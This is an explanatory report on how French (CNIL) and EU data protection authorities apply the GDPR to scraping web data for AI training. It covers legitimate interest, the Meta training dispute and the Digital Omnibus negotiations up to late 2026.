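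For the balancing test, the company has to look at each forum. It leaves out one that blocks bots through robots.txt and another that shows posts only to registered members. On the remaining forums, people knew that strangers would read their advice, and passing it on through a chatbot is fairly close to the original purpose. But they may not have expected a company to copy everything they wrote over ten years. The company could let people opt out by username, wait several months before training, remove duplicate posts to reduce memorisation and exclude older posts. With these safeguards, it would have a good case under both the French guidance and the Board's draft.

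A DIY company that scrapes a forum would be in a weaker position than the forum's own operator. In one of the CNIL's examples, a social network trains a chatbot on its users' public posts and puts a notice on its homepage with a direct link to the opt-out. The CNIL says this will generally be allowed. Forum members don't regularly visit the DIY company's site, so they might not notice an opt-out there. The CNIL encourages developers to ask the scraped sites to display the information too.

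The company may not have to notify every forum member individually. In one example from the Board's draft, a public notice is enough for a huge dataset of posts that spans twenty years and has no direct identifiers. In another, a developer collects recent discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as a mention of multiple sclerosis in a question about installing a ramp. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that this prohibition applies to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The CNIL relies on that judgment to conclude that collecting some sensitive data by accident is not automatically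 unlawful, provided that the developer tries to avoid it and deletes any such data it learns of.

Several respondents objected that the Court had considered search engines' role in informing the public, and that AI training is different. The CNIL kept its interpretation. Opinion 28/2024 did not address sensitive data, but in its 2026 draft the Board accepts that the judgment can be relevant and sets tighter conditions. Among other things, the developer's activity must have relevant similarities to a search engine's, and the developer must take measures at every stage, from filtering before collection to monitoring the chatbot's answers. The repair chatbot would not obviously meet the similarity condition, and the company would have to prove that it did.

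### The objection that nobody expects mass scraping

Many respondents told the CNIL that people cannot reasonably expect developers to scrape their data for AI training. The people whose data is scraped have no relationship with the developer and usually receive no notice. Someone who accepts that a search engine will index a page has not necessarily accepted that a company will train a model on it. Respondents also argued that nobody could have foreseen such training before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Some wanted a ban on scraping, or at least on using legitimate interest to justify it.

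The CNIL replied that no general conclusion was possible and that each case depended on the source and the safeguards. The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of the scraping sheet, acknowledges that people have little control over how others reuse their public data and that the CNIL has called for specific legislation. In the meantime, the CNIL applies existing law, which contains no blanket ban.

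This answer is reasonable for a recent post on a site that openly allows scraping, but less convincing for a post from 2012. The GDPR refers to what people expect when their data are collected. If that means the day of the scrape, a developer can argue that everyone now knows about AI training. But the post's author decided to publish it years earlier and may have forgotten it exists. A cut-off date, which the Board lists among its possible safeguards, would address this objection better than any notice.

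Civil society groups also argued that developers should ask for consent, and that data from people who agreed would be enough to train a model. The CNIL correctly answered that the GDPR does not rank consent above other legal bases, but it did not address whether data from consenting people would be enough. If a model trained only on that data worked just as well, scraping everyone else's would fail the necessity test. Developers say they need large and varied datasets, and an authority would have to examine the evidence for each model.

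### The objection that the conditions are too heavy

Industry broadly supports the CNIL's choice of legal basis, and disagreement is mainly about the conditions attached to it. The data policy think tank CIPL (2024) agreed in its response to the CNIL that legitimate interest was more appropriate than consent for developing AI.

Several respondents opposed the mandatory measures, especially those that apply before collection. One asked whether effective filters existed. Others said that deleting irrelevant data immediately was disproportionate at this scale, and that it was hard to say what would be irrelevant to a general-purpose model. The CNIL kept the measures. If a developer cannot filter out a category such as children's data, it has to exclude the types of site that typically contain it. This gives developers a practical way to comply, but it could also remove a lot of harmless text.

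Respondents also complained that they could not tell which additional safeguards they had to adopt. Some thought an unconditional opt-out went beyond the GDPR, which already defines when people can object. Many considered opt-out lists unworkable because a developer often cannot match a person to scraped text. The CNIL said the safeguards were not obligatory in themselves but some might be necessary in a particular case. This gives little guidance to a company deciding what to build, which may not learn that a measure was necessary until an authority investigates.

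The CNIL made some concessions. It suspended plans for a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI after many of the likely participants opposed it. It also changed its recommendation that developers collect only data that people had "manifestly" made public, because this would have required them to analyse users' intentions. Developers can now look for freely accessible pages whose authors know the pages are public. However, the older wording remains in the example of the acceptable text generator, so developers who want to rely on that example still have to analyse users' intentions.

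The Board's draft has drawn similar criticism. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the Board for admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily remove it from a model, but argues that the requirements do not always reflect those limits. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026) expects small but important changes rather than a new approach.

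### Enforcement and the Meta dispute

The CNIL has punished companies for scraping, although not for training chatbots. Mondaq's *Web Scraping for AI Training in France* describes two cases. Clearview had collected photographs from the internet for a facial recognition system. Kaspr had built a database from LinkedIn that included contact details users had chosen to show only to some people, and the CNIL found that this went beyond what those users could expect. Both cases were relatively easy, since Clearview used biometric data and Kaspr ignored people's privacy settings. Neither shows how the CNIL would judge a developer that trained a language model on open forums and followed its guidance.

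The most prominent test of legitimate interest as a basis for AI training concerned Meta. In April 2025 the company announced that it would resume its plan, paused the year before, to train its models on public posts and comments by adult users in the EU. It excluded private messages and gave users a form to object. The privacy group noyb argued that Meta needed users' consent, and the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training.

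The Irish authority, which leads on Meta's cross-border cases, did not block the plans. It said on 21 May that Meta had made improvements at its request, including clearer notices and an easier objection form, and it asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked. Two days later, the Cologne court refused the injunction. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve its aim as effectively by less intrusive means. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or change their settings. Meta began training on 27 May. Hamburg's data protection authority, which had been considering urgent measures, decided not to pursue them.

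The court also saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to obtain consent before combining personal data from different services. In guidance published a month later, the CNIL warned that this law may require consent even when a developer could otherwise rely on legitimate interest.

The Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings, so it assessed the facts only provisionally. The ruling is also of limited help to companies that scrape other people's websites, because Meta could notify its users inside its own apps and give them a form to fill in. Even then, someone without an account whose name appeared in a friend's public post might never have seen the notice.

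## How has Denis placed French guidance within the European position?

Denis presents the CNIL's work on AI as part of a common European effort. In her foreword to the CNIL's 2024 report, published in April 2025, she said the authority would keep clarifying the law on AI "dans le cadre des travaux européens" (as part of European work). The CNIL launched its programme on generative AI a month after the Board created the ChatGPT taskforce, and published its guidance on the status of AI models seven months after the Board's opinion.

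### The order of the French and European texts

The CNIL announced an AI action plan on 16 May 2023, prompted by generative AI such as ChatGPT. Its first guidance sheets, published on 8 April 2024, explained how developers should apply basic GDPR rules, such as defining a purpose, using no more data than necessary and deciding how long to keep them. On 10 June it opened a consultation on harder questions, which included the questionnaire about AI models and seven draft sheets on legitimate interest, scraping, open-source models, informing people, people's rights, data annotation and security.

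| Date | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2023 | Board | Creates the ChatGPT taskforce |
| 16 May 2023 | CNIL | Announces its AI action plan |
| 8 April 2024 | CNIL | Publishes its first AI sheets |
| 23 May 2024 | Taskforce | Dates its report on ChatGPT |
| 10 June 2024 | CNIL | Opens its consultation on models and legitimate interest |
| 4 September 2024 | Irish authority | Asks the Board for an opinion |
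| 17 December 2024 | Board | Adopts Opinion 28/2024 |
| 7 February 2025 | CNIL | Publishes recommendations on information and rights |
| 19 June 2025 | CNIL | Publishes its sheets on legitimate interest and scraping |
| 22 July 2025 | CNIL | Publishes its guidance on the status of models |

The CNIL was asking much the same questions almost three months before the Irish authority requested the Board's opinion, so it was not simply reacting to that opinion. But this does not show that the CNIL prompted the request or shaped the Board's answers. The taskforce, of which the CNIL was a member, had discussed legitimate interest and scraping in a report shortly before the French consultation opened, so either could have influenced the other. The consultation closed on 1 October 2024, while the Board was preparing its opinion. The CNIL could have used the replies in the Board's discussions, but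 it is not clear whether it did.

The CNIL promised to pass on general questions about legitimate interest raised by respondents to the consultation to the Board, which was finalising separate guidelines on that legal basis for all sectors.

The opinion's effect on the French texts is also hard to measure. Some respondents wanted developers to consider only the risks that arise during development. The CNIL refused because some problems that appear when people use a model, such as discrimination, can result from unrepresentative training data. It noted that the Board's opinion took the same approach, but the CNIL's draft had already included these risks, so the opinion supported its position without changing it.

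### Denis on AI regulation

In her written answers to the National Assembly in January 2024, Denis summed up her regulatory strategy as "consulter, clarifier, contrôler" (consult, clarify, inspect). She said the CNIL had applied it to advertising cookies and mobile apps, and that a second term would be a chance to extend it to other technologies. She did not name AI in that passage, but the CNIL's work on AI has followed the first two steps closely. The third is less advanced, and in her 2025 foreword Denis wrote that the CNIL still had to develop methods and tools for inspecting AI systems.

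Denis told the Assembly that the CNIL's enforcement was meant less to punish organisations than to bring them into compliance. The CNIL also runs a "sandbox", in which its lawyers and engineers advise innovative projects for six months. She stressed that participants get no exemption from the law, even temporarily.

When Denis wrote these answers, legislators were still finalising the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. She argued that the Act would complement the GDPR rather than replace it, so an AI system that uses personal data would have to comply with both. She also said that AI changes constantly and needs a legal framework "suffisamment plastique" (flexible enough) to adapt.

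Denis expected the CNIL to keep explaining the GDPR, inspecting AI developers and handling complaints, whatever role the AI Act gave it. She also made a case for the CNIL as France's coordinating authority under the new law, citing its expertise in AI and its experience working with regulators in other sectors. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and is France's highest administrative court, had recommended a similar role for it in 2022. Denis left the decision to the public authorities, but she was a candidate for reappointment at an institution that stood to gain powers. Her legal argument does not depend on that interest, because the AI Act as adopted leaves the GDPR in force.

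In her 2025 foreword, Denis put AI first among the CNIL's priorities for 2025–2028 and compared generative AI to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s. She also said that a main objective of the CNIL's international strategy was to consolidate its influence by promoting a balance between innovation and protection. This shows an ambition to influence the Board, which is weaker evidence than a record of actual influence.

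### The February 2025 recommendations

On 7 February 2025, during an international AI summit organised by France, the CNIL published recommendations on informing people and respecting their rights. The announcement, *AI and GDPR* (2025), began with the claim that the GDPR "enables the development of innovative and responsible AI in Europe".

The CNIL supported this claim with several flexible readings of the law. A developer that cannot predict every use of a general-purpose model may instead describe the type of system and its main functions. It may use a very large dataset if it selects and cleans the data to avoid unnecessary personal information. It may keep valuable datasets for longer if it has a good reason and secures them, and it may often reuse databases it finds online.

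The CNIL's draft would have required developers to give "sufficiently precise" information about their sources, including the addresses of scraped pages. Many respondents objected that the GDPR did not explicitly require this, that it would reveal trade secrets and that it could help attackers extract data. Others replied that people usually do not know that a developer has used their data.

The CNIL made some concessions on how much detail developers must give about their data sources. A developer that can contact people individually must still tell them precisely where it got their data. If it can only publish a general notice, the detail required depends on how many sources it used. It must normally identify them if there were only a few, but if it scraped thousands of websites, it can usually list categories of sources and perhaps some of the main sites. The CNIL now treats publishing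 every web address only as good practice.

This is a practical compromise, but it fits poorly with the CNIL's explanation that the duty exists so people can find out whether a developer has used their data. Someone who once wrote for a small gardening blog will learn little from a notice that mentions "publicly accessible blogs".

Suppose a chatbot repeats an old website's false claim about a woman, and she asks the developer to correct it. Under the CNIL's recommendations on rights, the developer does not have to keep identifying details solely to answer such requests, but she can supply the page's address to help it find the text. Correcting the training data does not change an already trained model, so the CNIL recommends that the developer retrain the model, which it can do periodically, if it still has the data. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can filter the chatbot's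 output instead, provided it shows that the filter works and that users cannot get around it.

Some respondents said retraining was always disproportionate for general-purpose models because of the cost, while others thought that retraining every six months or so was realistic. One argued that the GDPR contained no explicit basis for excusing developers. A trade association doubted that filters worked well enough. Filters also offer little protection once the developer publishes the model's parameters.

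The recommendations show that the GDPR, at least as the CNIL interprets it, leaves room for AI development. This does not establish that the GDPR "enables" innovation, because the CNIL offered no comparison with what developers could have built under other rules. Some of the flexibility also comes from accepting vaguer notices and weaker remedies for the people whose data developers use.

### How much freedom national authorities keep

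The CNIL could settle many details itself because Opinion 28/2024 left them open. Each authority still decides whether a developer's evidence is convincing, what people could reasonably expect, which safeguards are sufficient and whether to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model.

The risk is that authorities will reach different conclusions. Some respondents to the French consultation asked about harmonisation across Europe. Others cited divergences within the EU and wanted the CNIL to recognise commercial interests more explicitly. The concern is reasonable, because in 2025 a developer that ignored robots.txt could satisfy the Board's opinion and still fall short of the French guidance.

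The one-stop shop reduces this problem, but only for companies with a main establishment in the EU.

The case for flexibility is that AI models differ too much for one detailed rule to cover them all. Safeguards suitable for a hospital's internal classifier could be far too weak for a chatbot trained on the open web, and a fixed list of attacks to test would soon be out of date. The CNIL defended case-by-case assessment on similar grounds and added examples to make the results easier to predict.

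When respondents asked about harmonisation, the CNIL told them that the Board was working on it. Besides the opinion, it cited three projects it was taking part in: the Board's guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, the Board's guidelines on scraping, and the European Commission's codes of practice under the AI Act.

That answer has held up fairly well on scraping, where the Board's 2026 draft moved closer to the French position. But it meant asking companies to wait, and common guidelines can harmonise only the criteria, so two authorities can apply the same balancing test to the same forum posts and still disagree about what the people who wrote them expected. The Board could settle such a disagreement in a cross-border dispute, and the EU Court of Justice could do so if a case reached it.

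### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. It aims to simplify the rules and cut companies' compliance costs, with expected savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could use it to identify someone. This resembles the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, although critics thought the definition went further. The proposal would also have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymised data. A new Article 88c would have stated expressly that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

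The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The two bodies also saw no need for Article 88c, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. This is consistent with the Board's 2024 opinion, which already allows developers to rely on legitimate interest. If legislators kept the article, the two bodies wanted more clarity about the assessment and the right to object, and more transparency.

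In an interview published on 23 March 2026, Denis similarly warned that changing the definition could create legal uncertainty (Newman, 2026, *EU cookie regulation at risk if centralized in Ireland*). She also warned that plans to make the Irish authority responsible for cookies across the EU could put enforcement of cookie rules at risk.

The concern about uncertainty is well founded. If legislators adopted new wording so soon after the Court's ruling, companies would have to work out whether it confirmed the ruling or went beyond it, and developers might have to reassess models they had only just tested. But a clear definition in the law, unlike guidelines, would bind every authority.

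The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, circulated its first compromise on 20 February, before Denis's interview, so the interview cannot explain its contents. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dropped the proposed definition and the Commission's powers over pseudonymisation. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed both changes. In comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), the French government also welcomed keeping the existing definition, as interpreted by the Court. These were the government's views, not the CNIL's.

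Article 88c lasted a little longer. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argued that it could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data was acceptable. Latvia told the Council of the EU that the article raised concerns about the GDPR's coherence and its principle of treating all technologies alike. A second compromise, dated 15 April, explicitly rejected the article. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the effect, because without the article developers could still rely on the GDPR's general provision on legitimate interest.

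The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, with the Board providing technical and legal guidance. AI training would continue to rely on the general provision, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The position would also let developers use sensitive data for AI training under new safeguards, which could give them a firmer legal basis than the search engine case law the CNIL currently relies on.

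Some supporters of reform think the compromise leaves too little of it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised it in June for moving much of the substance into explanatory passages and Board guidance, which do not bind companies the way the law's main text does. The compromise would give the Board a larger role, so coordination between national authorities would matter more.

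The proposal is still far from becoming law. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiations with the Council only after that. The AI Act simplification measures it approved on 16 June 2026 are separate from the GDPR reform. As of December 2026, the GDPR's definition of personal data and its rules on legitimate interest remain unchanged.
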